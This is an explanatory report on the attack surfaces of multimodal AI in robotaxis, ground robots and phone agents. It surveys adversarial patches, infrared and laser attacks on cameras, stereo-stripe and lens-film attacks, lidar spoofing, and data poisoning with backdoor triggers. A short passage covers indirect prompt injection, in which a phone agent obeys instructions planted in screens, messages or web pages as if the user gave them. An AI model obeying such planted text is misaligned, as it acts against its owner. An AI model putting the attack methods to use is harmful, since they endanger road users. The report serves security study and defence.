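# Attack surfaces of multimodal AI in smartphones and self-driving cars: which inputs an adversary can reach

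## Which inputs do these systems take, and who besides the owner can reach them?

Multimodal AI is software that works on several kinds of data at once, such as images, sound, text and distance measurements. In 2026 it drives taxis without a human driver, operates apps for phone owners and guides robots around obstacles. All of these systems depend on outside data, and people other than the owner supply much of it, including road signs, noises and text messages.

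An input channel is any path by which data reaches the AI, including sensors, radio receivers, screens, messages, maps and the model's training data. A system's attack surface is all the input channels and components through which an adversary could affect it. Its size depends first on what the product senses.

### What the products sense

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, opened its robotaxis to riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) says this brought the service to 14 US cities, and *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (dpa-AFX, 2026) puts the fleet at more than 4,000 vehicles. The newest vehicles, the Ojai minivans, carry the company's sixth generation of sensors, which Waymo (2024) announced as 13 cameras, 4 lidar units, 6 radars and an array of external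 microphones, with overlapping views up to 500 metres away. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. Radar does the same with radio waves and also measures speed.

Waymo (2026) uses each sensor for a different task. Cameras detect the colours of traffic lights and read road signs. Short-range lidars add exact distances to the camera images, which matters near pedestrians and opening car doors. Radar tracks the distance, speed and size of objects in rain and snow, and microphones pick up sirens and railroad crossings, often before an emergency vehicle comes into view.

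Other makers use different sets of sensors. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on the sensing side of self-driving cars, gives indicative sensor counts for several of them. It lists 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar for Tesla. For Drive Pilot, the Mercedes-Benz system that takes over driving under limited conditions, it lists more than ten cameras, a forward lidar, at least five radars, ultrasonic sensors, microphones, detailed maps and precise satellite positioning. An adversary can therefore use a forged road sign to reach the cameras on all of these cars, but a forged laser echo only works against those with lidar.

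The main change on phones in 2026 is the agent, an AI that reads the screen and operates apps for the user. Google's version is part of a set of features called Gemini Intelligence, which Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android* described as a computer-use agent for phones. In November, Thirumalai (2026) announced the features for more devices in *Gemini Intelligence*, including the Pixel 10 and the Motorola Signature 27. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) let the agent buy groceries, order food and arrange rides, with imperfect results.

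Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists Gemini's inputs, including speech, photos, videos, files, shared screens, call and message logs, contacts, location and the content of connected apps such as email. Apple released Siri AI to the public as a beta on September 14, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta* (2026). MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* reports that Siri AI can draw on emails, texts, files, photos and notes and can read whatever is on the screen. Siri acts through tools that app makers build into their apps, while Gemini can also operate an app through its ordinary screen.

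Ground robots, used for example in industrial automation and search and rescue, carry a related set of sensors. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey) by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describes how such a robot estimates its own movement from wheel encoders, which count wheel turns, and an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. Cameras and lidar often refine that estimate. The robot determines its overall position using satellite positioning or a stored map of free and occupied space.

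### One moment in a car

Suppose a cyclist comes out from behind a parked van ahead of a robotaxi. The cameras capture images of her, the lidar produces a point cloud (a set of measured points in three dimensions), and the radar measures her distance, angle and speed. The car's computer filters these readings, aligns them in time and corrects for the position of each sensor.

Sensor fusion then combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings or of the vehicle's position. Engineers can fuse the raw data (early fusion), the features that models have extracted from it (middle fusion), or each sensor's finished decision (late fusion). Gupta and Passerone explain that early and middle fusion merge the streams before any independent check, so a disturbance in one sensor can spread into the shared estimate. Late fusion keeps separate decisions that the system can compare.

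Detection picks out an object, and classification labels it as a cyclist. Localization works out where the car is, typically by satellite or by matching camera images against a high-definition map. It must be precise enough to identify the car's lane, not just its street. Tracking links detections from successive frames into one moving object with a speed and a direction. Prediction estimates where the cyclist will go next. The planner chooses the car's trajectory, a series of waypoints that each have a position, an orientation and their rates of change. Control turns the trajectory into throttle, steering and braking.

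A ground robot runs a shorter version of this chain. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the robot senses nearby obstacles, plans a path from its current location to a known goal and adjusts the path when something unexpected blocks it. Self-driving cars also track other road users and predict their movements. Some newer cars and robots replace most of the chain with a single vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction directly into movements.

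### One request on a phone

A Pixel's microphone stays on standby for the phrase "Hey Google" so that its owner can make requests aloud. Google acknowledges that a similar noise can activate the assistant by accident. If Gemini responds, Google treats what the microphone picked up like any normal request.

Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes how Gemini carries out a task in a ride app. Gemini may ask for details and present a plan for the owner to confirm. It then opens the app in a virtual phone environment on the device and works there in the background, taking screenshots as it goes. The task therefore requires a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text (here, in effect, with the next thing to tap or type). Each tap brings up a new screen, which becomes the next input.

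The touchscreen remains an input throughout, because the owner can stop the agent or take over by hand. Gemini may pause and hand control to the owner for passwords, payment details and the final step of a transaction. Google says it aims to have Gemini ask for confirmation before sending a message or changing a delivery address.

Other requests start with the camera or with what is on the screen. Engadget reported Google's example of a hotel guest who sees a travel brochure and asks Gemini to find a similar tour. Google's *Use screen actions to chat with the Gemini mobile app* describes another feature, in which the owner taps a suggestion and the phone uploads the current screen, file or web address as context. The screenshot could include a notification showing at that moment.

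*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI models that run on the phone itself, calls the input to such models "user-governed" because the user ordinarily controls what the phone captures before the model runs. The term suits an app that classifies a photo its owner has just taken. It fits an agent less well, because the owner chooses the task but a driver, a restaurant or an advertiser may have written the text on the next screen.

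In an indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions, as text, an image or sound, in material that a model processes, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Google warns that web pages, in-app content, emails, documents and multimedia can carry such instructions, which may be hidden from the owner. It also warns that its safeguards do not guarantee protection against every risk.

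### Who can write to each channel

What an adversary needs in order to reach a channel is the access level. Gupta and Passerone distinguish physical, remote and privileged access, which suits a car's sensors. For phones the word "remote" is too broad, since it covers both a transmitter across the street and an email from another continent. Five grades separate these cases:

- Nearby: the adversary is within range and touches nothing. Someone holds up a printed stop sign at the roadside.
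- Contact: the adversary touches the device. Someone picks up an unlocked phone and taps on it.
- Content: the adversary sends or publishes something that the system reads. A seller writes a product description in a shopping app that a phone agent will open.
- Software: the adversary runs code on the phone or inside the vehicle's network. A flashlight app that the owner installed has a second purpose.
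- Supply: the adversary contributes to the system's data, model or map. A contractor labels street photographs for a training set.

Each grade marks the minimum access an adversary needs to put a signal into the channel. The grades are not ordered by difficulty. Sending an email is far easier than aiming a laser at a moving car, even though the laser needs only the first grade. An adversary who has the required access may still fail in the attack.

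| Channel | What carries the signal | What the AI uses it for | Who writes to it in normal use | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras (car, robot) | Light | Lanes, signs, traffic lights, obstacles | Road authorities, advertisers, other road users | Nearby |
| Lidar (car, robot) | Laser pulses | Distance and shape | The sensor, through its own echoes | Nearby |
| Radar (car) | Radio waves | Distance and speed, also in bad weather | The sensor, through its own echoes | Nearby |
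| Ultrasonic sensors (some cars) | Sound above human hearing | Distances when parking | The sensor, through its own echoes | Nearby |
| External microphones (robotaxi) | Sound | Sirens, railroad crossings | Emergency vehicles, anyone within earshot | Nearby |
| Satellite positioning (car, robot, phone) | Radio waves | Position | Satellite operators | Nearby |
| Motion sensors (car, robot) | The vehicle's own movement | Changes of speed and direction | Nobody | Nearby |
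| High-definition map (car) | Stored data | Position within a lane | The map's makers and contributors | Supply |
| Internal network (car) | Digital data | Passing sensor readings to the computer | The car's own components | Software |
| Microphone (phone) | Sound | Wake phrase, spoken requests | The owner, anyone within earshot, any loudspeaker | Nearby |
| Camera (phone) | Light | Questions about things in view | Whoever made or placed what the owner points it at | Nearby or content |
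| Touchscreen (phone) | The electrical effect of a finger | Taps and typing | The owner | Contact; nearby for an electromagnetic signal at very short range |
| Screen contents (phone) | Text and images | Finding buttons, following a task | App makers, sellers, advertisers, other users | Content |
| Messages, emails, notifications (phone) | Text and images | Answers, summaries, replies | Anyone with the number or address | Content |
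| Web pages and files (phone) | Text, images, sound | Background for an answer or task | Anyone who publishes or shares them | Content |
| Other apps (phone) | Data that apps exchange | Shared content, actions | App makers | Software |
| Training data (all) | Stored images, recordings, text | Learning, before and between releases | Makers, data suppliers, users, website owners | Supply |

An adversary can reach most of a car's input channels, but only by being near the car or leaving something there. Most of a phone agent's channels are open to anyone who can put text where the agent will read it, so an adversary can reach many phones with a single piece of text.

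The sensors an adversary can reach differ in the skill and equipment needed to attack them. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability needed as low for ultrasonic sensors and for cameras, since a printed pattern may be enough to attack a camera. They rate it as medium for lidar, which takes a calibrated laser, and medium to high for radar, which takes programmable radio equipment.

### False input and data poisoning

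People use "injecting poisoned data" loosely for two different attacks, one made while the system is running and the other while its model is being trained. The defences against them have little in common.

A model's answer depends on its input and on its parameters, the numbers set by training. False input is manipulated data that someone gives to the running system. It leaves the parameters unchanged, so the attack ends when the false data stops arriving. Data poisoning is the manipulation of the data on which a model trains. It changes the parameters, and the model may then err even on unmanipulated input, in every vehicle or phone that runs it. A backdoor combines the two, since training plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

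A sticker on a stop sign can be used to feed a car false input or to trigger a poisoned model. In the first case, an attacker puts the sticker on a sign to confuse a passing car. In the second, an attacker first poisons the training set by adding photographs of stop signs with that sticker, all labelled as speed limits. The same sticker on a real sign then acts as the trigger.

Gupta and Passerone describe data poisoning formally. The adversary turns a training set D into D′ = D ∪ Δ, where Δ is the set of added, altered or mislabelled samples and contains at most ε of them (|Δ| ≤ ε). The adversary tries to make the trained model err as much as possible, either in general or on selected inputs, while keeping D′ similar enough to D to pass the developer's checks.

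Spoofing means sending a sensor a false signal that it registers as genuine. Jamming means drowning out the genuine signal so that the sensor measures nothing useful. An adversarial patch is a printed or projected pattern computed to make a vision model err.

Gupta and Passerone include the same distinction in a wider scheme. They matched sixteen known points of attack on biometric recognition systems, such as fingerprint readers, to the parts of a vehicle's vision system (in which they include lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors) and arrived at three attack surfaces. The data surface covers training, testing, calibration and stored operational data, which an adversary can poison or steal. The model surface covers the model's structure, parameters and processing logic. An adversary there can copy the model, tamper with it, find out whether a given item was in its training set, or infer its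 secrets from side effects such as power consumption. The input surface covers sensor observations and messages from outside while the car is driving. An adversary there can alter the input so that the model errs (evasion) or intercept data on its way from the sensors to the processing stage.

The three surfaces are connected, because poisoned training data produces a damaged model. Gupta and Passerone judge the input surface the most exposed in practice, because an attacker can use a cheap patch, printed sign or lamp without access to the vehicle's computer or its maker's training pipeline. They base this ranking, which covers only vehicles, on the literature and on reasoning about access; they did not measure how often attacks occur or succeed. For AI that runs on phones, Huang and colleagues similarly distinguish adversaries who control the input, those who access the stored model file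 and those who observe or disturb the model while it runs.

### What the adversary knows, and what a fooled component is worth

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the adversary knows the model's internals and can calculate which small change to an input pushes the answer furthest in the wrong direction. In a black-box attack, the adversary doesn't know the internals and has two main options. They can query the model repeatedly and observe its confidence scores or just its final decisions, or they can compute the attack on a substitute model and rely on it also working on the unknown one, which is called transfer. Transfer matters most for attacks on cars, because a stranger can rarely test thousands of images on someone else's car.

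An adversary may also be able to reach the model itself if it runs on a phone, because its file is stored on the device. Huang and colleagues describe how attackers can extract such models by reverse engineering or by copying them out of memory. An adversary who buys the same phone or downloads the same app may thus turn a black-box problem into a white-box one. A model that runs only in a company's data centre is not exposed in this way.

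Published tests often measure whether an attack makes one component err, for example whether a detector misses a sign in a set of images. To cause harm on the road, the error must also persist through fusion, tracking, prediction and planning and change what the car does. Zhang and colleagues examined 121 papers on attacks and defences with this requirement in mind, and they illustrate it with a ghost vehicle. An adversary fires laser pulses at a car's lidar so that it registers a vehicle that isn't there. The ghost has to appear very close to force hard braking directly, and placing one within five metres of a modern lidar remains difficult. A ghost at medium range that moves and persists over many frames is easier to produce. The tracker accepts it as a real object, the prediction module extends its path into the car's own, and the planner brakes hard.

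The route through prediction was worked out on paper. Two experts drew up each such chain by hand and then reconciled their versions. This one holds only if the false lidar signal outweighs the cameras in fusion. It still shows why an attack's success rate against a single component can overstate or understate the effect on the car, since later modules can filter an error out or turn a modest one into an emergency stop.

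Evidence about harm therefore has to come from closed-loop tests, in which the system's decisions change what it senses next, in simulation or on a real vehicle. Recorded images can't replace these tests because when a car brakes, the sign ahead stays in view longer, giving the detector extra frames that a recording made at constant speed doesn't contain. Phone agents need the same kind of test, because a model that follows a planted instruction on one screen may still need the owner's confirmation on the next.

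## What can a sign, a sticker or a light do to a car's cameras?

A camera is the easiest sensor on a car to reach because it records whatever light enters its lens. An attacker who wants to fool lidar or radar has to imitate the echo of the sensor's own signal at the right moment, but a camera sends out no signal to imitate. Everything in view is input, including billboards, stickers on a lamp post and the back of the van ahead.

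Road signs are an obvious target because they stand unguarded in public and cars have to respond to them. Much of the research on camera attacks concerns signs, including the broadest test on cars that people can buy.

### How an attacker computes a patch

A recognition model gives each possible label a score and picks the highest. To make an adversarial patch, an attacker searches for a pattern that gives a wrong label the highest score. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, measure progress by a margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. If a model looking at a stop sign gives "stop" 0.7 and "speed limit 50" 0.2, the margin is 0.5. The model misreads the sign once the margin falls below zero.

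Zimmer and colleagues lowered the margin with black-box queries. They tried random changes to the pattern and kept the ones that helped. This took about 128 queries on average in one of their simulated scenarios.

A pattern tuned to a single photograph would probably fail on the road, where the sign grows, tilts and changes brightness as the car approaches. Attackers therefore use expectation over transformation, which means searching for the pattern that works best on average over many simulated views:

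minimise over δ: E_{ω∼Ω} [ L(ω(x + δ)) ]

Here x is the image of the sign, δ is the pattern, ω is a random change of view from a set Ω, and L is the margin. The program renders the patterned sign nearer and farther away, at an angle, brighter or darker, and blurred by motion. It then adjusts the pattern to lower the average margin, and repeats. Zimmer and colleagues limited Ω to realistic changes, such as viewing angles of up to 35 degrees, because it is hard to find a pattern that works when the search covers too many effects.

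Attackers use these searches for different ends. In a hiding attack, stickers on a real sign keep the model from detecting it, which requires every score to stay below the level at which the model reports an object. In an appearing attack, a poster makes the model report a sign that no road authority put there. A misclassification attack turns one sign into another, such as a stop sign into a speed limit. All of these need only nearby access, because the attacker touches the sign and not the car. (Readable words on a sign are a separate problem for cars run by large models that can read.)

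Posters can create false obstacles too. Gupta and Passerone describe AdvRoad, a poster that blends into the road surface and causes camera-based detectors to report an object where it lies. Its inventors validated it both digitally and physically. An attacker could also try to delay detection. USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the programme of a vehicle security conference held in August, includes an attack by University of Delaware researchers that fills an image with phantom objects while leaving the real detections in place. In tests on detection models, without a car, the extra objects slowed the models beyond the limit for real-time use.

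### Demonstrations before 2025

Researchers have been altering stop signs for years. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, list six studies from 2017 to 2024 that used stickers or posters to hide signs or make false ones appear in the physical world. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack in which patterns resembling dirt on the road misled a lane-centring system, so that the vehicle steered left. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015) describes attacks on a Mobileye C2-270, a driver-assistance camera.

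Almost none of the sign studies tested a commercially sold car, and Wang and colleagues found only two that did. One used a single Tesla model and the other a single unnamed vehicle, and both tried each attack only once.

### The test on cars that people can buy

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They listed five candidates (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but did not reveal which four they used, calling them C1 to C4. They estimate that the brands account for at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023.

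The researchers tested only hiding attacks, on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both, which gives five pairs of car and sign. For each pair they tried three attacks from earlier papers, RP2, SIB and FTE. They computed each attack on two publicly available detection models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which makes 30 combinations in total. They relied on the attacks also working on the car's own model, which they did not know.

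The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. A researcher drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away, three times per combination. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard failed to display a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit sign as the car passed it. The timing differs because these cars show a new limit only once it applies.

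All four cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. With the altered signs, 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect in any run. The other two succeeded in all three runs, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. In the original papers, the same attacks had transferred to other research models 51.6% of the time on average.

Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from C2. RP2 worked only when computed on Faster R-CNN, and SIB only when computed on YOLOv5. No attack hid the speed limit sign from C2. The transfer rates reported in the original papers were also a poor guide to which attack would succeed. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, and still fooled C2 every time, while FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and fooled none of the four cars.

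The low overall rate is unlikely to come from errors in rebuilding the attacks. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and tested them on the models used in the original papers. The rates for RP2 and FTE were within about three percentage points of the published ones, and the rate for SIB was considerably higher than published.

The two 100% results rest on three runs each, and an attack that works half the time would succeed in all three runs one time in eight. But each run gave the car many chances to detect the sign, which makes a lucky streak less likely. The test speed of 5 mph is a larger weakness. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the cars had far more time to detect a sign than they would have on the road. The test also measured what the dashboard displayed,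 not whether a car braked.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than inventing one

Wang and colleagues think one major cause may be that cars keep signs in memory. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 still treated the sign as present in every run. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object for at most three seconds after losing it, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

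If a car stores each sign it detects, an attack that hides a sign fails once the car detects that sign anywhere on the approach. The same memory helps an attack that makes a fake sign appear, because the car stores the sign after a single false detection.

As a simplified example, suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time on each chance must work on all ten, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. An appearing attack that works only 20% of the time on each chance must work at least once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, more than twice as high.

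Wang and colleagues turned the same reasoning into a metric. They divide the distance d, from which the model normally detects the sign, into n segments and measure the share of images in each segment on which the attack works. For hiding they call this share f_HA,i, and for appearing f_AA,i. If the car moves at speed v and needs time t to store a sign, it has d/(vt) chances to store it, and each measured segment stands for d/(nvt) of them. The success rates for the whole approach are then:

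SysHA = ∏ (f_HA,i)^(d/(nvt))

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − f_AA,i)^(d/(nvt))

To apply the hiding formula, the researchers photographed printed stop signs outdoors and ran the images through research models. They averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

| Hiding attack | White-box: average per image | White-box: with sign memory | Transfer: average per image | Transfer: with sign memory |
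|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

FTE's results show why the rates fall so far. In the white-box test, it hid the sign in 88.9% of images taken within 5 metres but in only 3.1% of those taken from 15 to 20 metres. A car with sign memory would almost certainly have stored the sign at the longer range, so hiding it at close range would have come too late.

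The metric also reverses the ranking of attacks. Measured per image, SIB's white-box hiding attack is about three times as effective as its appearing attack. With sign memory included, the appearing attack succeeds 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. When transferred to unknown models, the appearing attack still succeeds 64.2% of the time. Nesting a short-range pattern inside a larger long-range one raised an appearing attack's average per-image success by 22 percentage points, but with memory included, success rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

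These revised figures are calculations that treat each chance as independent. But successive images of the same sign are very similar, so a model that misses it once is likely to miss it again. That makes hiding a sign somewhat easier, and making a false one appear somewhat harder, than calculated. Nobody in this study showed the four cars a false sign, so the high rates for appearing attacks still need to be tested on commercial vehicles.

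Sign memory alone can't explain the road test results. Every attack on C1 failed even though it showed no sign memory, while C2, the only car the attacks fooled, does remember stop signs. Differences between the carmakers' undisclosed models and the research models probably matter too, but Wang and colleagues couldn't inspect the cars' internal systems.

### Projected light, lasers and infrared

Unlike a sticker, which stays on the sign for others to find, light disappears when the attacker switches it off. Gupta and Passerone describe several attacks that use light. One team used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classification model classified it as 80 km/h. Another attack, GhostStripe, uses light-emitting diodes that flicker too fast for people to notice. Many cameras record an image line by line, so the flicker shows up as stripes across the sign. The attack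 therefore depends on both the camera and the recognition model, and its developers report that it consistently fooled the two together. A third team made reflective patches that are inconspicuous by day but cause recognition errors at night, when a car's headlights strike them.

Lasers can add bright streaks or coloured circles to the camera's image. Earlier laser attacks were hard to use in real time because they needed constant adjustment. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* summarises a 2026 study of fixed laser patterns, which need no adjustment but still made object recognition less accurate and interfered with combining camera and lidar data. The study tested the patterns on images and models. Zimmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who only wants to blind the camera has the harder task of keeping a light aimed at a moving car.

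One attack uses near-infrared light, which people can't see but many camera sensors can detect. An infrared lamp shines through a printed film and casts a pattern onto the sign. The sign looks normal to a driver, but the car's camera records it as partly discoloured. The equipment costs less than $50. The attack requires access to the model's scores for test images and a camera without an infrared filter. According to Zimmer and colleagues, many makers leave the filter out because it costs money, weakens vision in low light and makes lane markings harder to detect.

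The attack weakens as daylight gets stronger. In simulations with German signs, it caused a stop sign to be read as a speed limit sign in 76.4% of cases at 10 lux, which is near darkness (lux measures the light falling on a surface), but in only 1.3% at 5,000 lux. Hiding a sign from the YOLOv8 detector worked in 100% of cases at 10 lux and still in 84.5% at 5,000 lux. Wang and colleagues measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux on their sunny rooftop, far above the brightest simulated condition, so an attacker would probably have more success at dusk, at night or in shade.

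Simulation may somewhat understate how well the attack works. When Zimmer and colleagues used photographs of signs under real infrared light, every attempt succeeded, compared with 88% to 94% for simulated light. They also tested the attack from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h, and report success rates of up to 100% across their physical experiments. These tests provide evidence about a camera in motion, but the targets were research models, so the results don't show how a commercial car would respond.

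Light can affect lane detection as well. *Beyond the Glow* found that luminescent markers caused lane-detection models to fail between about a third of the time and all of the time. The study confirmed the risk on a physical device running Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

### Stripes that change the distance

Some vehicles and robots measure distance with a stereo camera, a pair of cameras mounted side by side. The nearer an object is, the more its position differs between the two images. The software finds the same point in both images and measures this shift, called the disparity. It then calculates the distance Z = fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the spacing between the cameras and d is the disparity.

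The software finds the matching point by comparing a small area of the left image with candidates in the right image and taking the best fit. Regular stripes produce several equally good fits. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as a matching cost C(x, d) that is about the same as C(x, d + ns), where s is the spacing of the pattern and n is any whole number.

For example, if two cameras are 0.3 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, disparities of 20 and 40 pixels also match, and the software may place the object at 15 or 7.5 metres.

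The University of Florida announced tests of this weakness in September 2026 (*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). The team, working with two Japanese universities, found it in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, the perception system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The work included simulations and a real vehicle at the university's test facility. The announcement omits success rates and whether the vehicle was moving when the pattern misled it. The full study is due in November.

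The stripes are a safety problem as well as a security problem. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that a fence or any other regularly spaced object can produce the same error without an attacker.

The Florida team also reports that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. *DepthVanish* concludes that small patches need a more structured design than a simple repeated pattern. Repeating a pattern inside a patch 7 metres away hardly affected the model, which estimated the distance at 7.1 metres.

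Two other studies tested such designs outside pure simulation. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) mounted cameras on a ground robot at the height of those on a typical SUV and drove it towards patches, collecting about 144 image pairs per test. The robot had no lidar to measure true distances, so the researchers estimated the correct values from the images. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) tested a camouflage texture that covered a whole object, both in simulation and on real stereo images. When the researchers added the rest of a self-driving system, the full system missed obstacles and planned faulty paths. Neither study shows how a commercial car would react, and cars that don't use a stereo pair of cameras to measure distance are not exposed to this attack.

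### Film over the sensor

The attacks so far change the scene in front of the car, but an attacker can also change the camera itself, for example by putting a sticker on the lens. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such changes put a consistent artefact in the captured image, and extends the idea to physical imperfections of the lens. The attacker has to touch the camera but does not have to predict which sign the car will pass.

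A study from the Technical University of Munich, which won the best paper award at VehicleSec 2026, describes what it calls a perspective-shift attack. The researchers covered sensors with direction-turning film, which bends light by a fixed angle. The picture stays clear, but everything in it appears in the wrong direction. With a shift of 20 degrees, an object 20 metres straight ahead would appear almost 7 metres to one side, or about two lanes away.

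The film works on lidar for the same reason. A lidar unit calculates positions as if its pulse travelled in the direction it was sent and the echo came back the same way. If film bends the light, the unit can still measure a plausible distance but assigns it to the wrong place. According to USENIX's summary of the study, a 20-degree shift seriously disturbed camera-based lane detection and lidar odometry, which estimates the car's own movement by comparing successive point clouds. The researchers warn that such errors could send a car into the opposite lane.

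Object detectors' confidence barely fell, even though the objects had moved, so a monitor that checks for falling confidence would probably miss the attack. The team tested the attack in simulation, in the laboratory and on an autonomous research vehicle. That is stronger evidence than most camera attacks have, but it does not include a test on a robotaxi in service.

In *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, Laskov (2026) stresses that the attacker must physically place the film on the sensor. He notes that these sensors are accessible from outside the car and that few owners check them for tape. The need for physical contact may not be much of an obstacle when a car is parked on the street.

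### Defences for the camera, and their limits

Sign memory already gives some protection against hiding attacks. Wang and colleagues point out that any further defence against hiding only has to let the car detect the sign once during the approach. A defence against appearing attacks has to work every time the car could detect the false sign, because a single failure puts that sign into memory.

An infrared filter removes the light that Zimmer and colleagues' attack depends on, but it worsens the camera's night vision. It doesn't stop attacks that use visible light or printed patterns. The researchers also mention new day-and-night sensors that are meant to combine natural colours by day with infrared sensitivity at night. Such a sensor would help the car after dark, when the attack is strongest, only if it could also separate infrared from visible light.

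Software can look for signs of manipulation instead. Zimmer and colleagues found that their attack withstood existing defences, so they built a detector that separates the sign into regions and looks for the infrared pattern. It reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) of up to 99%. The laser study that Vanderbilt summarises reports more than 90% accuracy for a detector running on a compact computer. That may be too low for a car, because a typical camera takes 20 images a second, and a detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary image in ten would raise two false alarms every second. The detector would need to combine evidence from many images before the car could act on its warnings. Detectors built for one kind of pattern may also miss other kinds, especially if the attacker can test new patterns against them.

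To detect the film attack, the Munich team proposes looking for optical traces of the film and for implausible scenes, such as a road that consistently runs off to one side. Inspecting and cleaning the sensors is simpler, and a fleet operator can do it every day, but a private owner probably won't.

Rampazzi's team tried to remove the cause of the stereo error instead of just training on more striped images. They changed conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing the wrong depth, and they modified AI models to respond differently to such patterns. But if several distances fit the images equally well, the two cameras may not provide enough information to pick the right one. The car would then need a distance measurement from another sensor, such as lidar. That works for finding the distance to a van, but not for reading the number on a speed sign.

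## Can lidar, radar, satellite positioning and motion sensors be fed false signals?

Lidar can supply the distance that a pair of cameras misjudges, but only if its measurement is genuine. Lidar, radar and satellite receivers all work by timing a signal, so an attacker who sends a similar signal at the right moment can change what they measure. Motion sensors don't receive outside signals, but sound and radio waves can disturb them. All of these attacks need only nearby access.

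### How a laser pulse becomes a false point

A lidar unit calculates distance from the delay between its pulse and the echo:

d = c · Δt / 2

Here c is the speed of light and Δt is the delay. The formula divides by two because the light travels out and back. An echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) late therefore makes a point appear 15 metres farther away. To place a false point to within a metre, an attacker has to time a pulse to within about 7 nanoseconds.

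An attacker can send false pulses to a lidar to add points where there is no object (injection) or to make real points disappear (removal). The simplest injection attack records the lidar's pulse and sends it back. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* demonstrated this in 2015, but its false points always appeared farther away than the attacker's device. This is because lidar calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return, and the device can only reply after the pulse reaches it.

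To fake an object nearer than their own position, an attacker must fire before the lidar's pulse reaches them, so they have to predict when it will arrive. This is possible with older lidars because they fire in a fixed sequence, so an attacker who detects one pulse can work out the timing of the following ones.

### Why injected points failed against Apollo in 2019

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, detect a false obstacle about five metres in front of the car. They rebuilt an existing injection technique and tried different shapes and angles, including a fake wall, but Apollo didn't report an obstacle in any of these trials.

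Apollo discards lidar points that lie off the road, sorts the rest into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and calculates a few statistics for each cell, such as the height and number of its points. A neural network then estimates how likely each cell is to belong to an obstacle, and the software groups the likely cells into objects.

Cao and colleagues suspect that their injected points covered too narrow an angle, about 8 degrees horizontally. At a distance of five metres, that angle spans about 70 centimetres, while the back of a 1.8-metre-wide car would span about 20 degrees.

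They then used full knowledge of the neural network to search for arrangements of points that it would wrongly detect as an obstacle. Ordinary optimisation worked in about 30% of cases, and adding a broader search over possible positions raised this to around 75%. In Apollo's simulator, using recorded driving data, the false obstacles made a moving car brake suddenly and kept a car at a red light from ever setting off. These results came from a model of what the laser could do, not from firing at a moving car.

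### Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting

Many newer lidars vary when they fire, a feature known as timing randomisation. The attacker can't predict the next pulse, so injected points end up at random distances. If the firing time varies by 100 nanoseconds, for example, a fake wall is smeared over 15 metres.

An attacker can still erase an object when the lidar randomises its pulse timing, because erasing doesn't require knowing when the lidar fires. The attack, which is closer to jamming than to spoofing, sends a constant stream of strong pulses that overwrite the genuine echoes with random distances, so the object is lost in noise.

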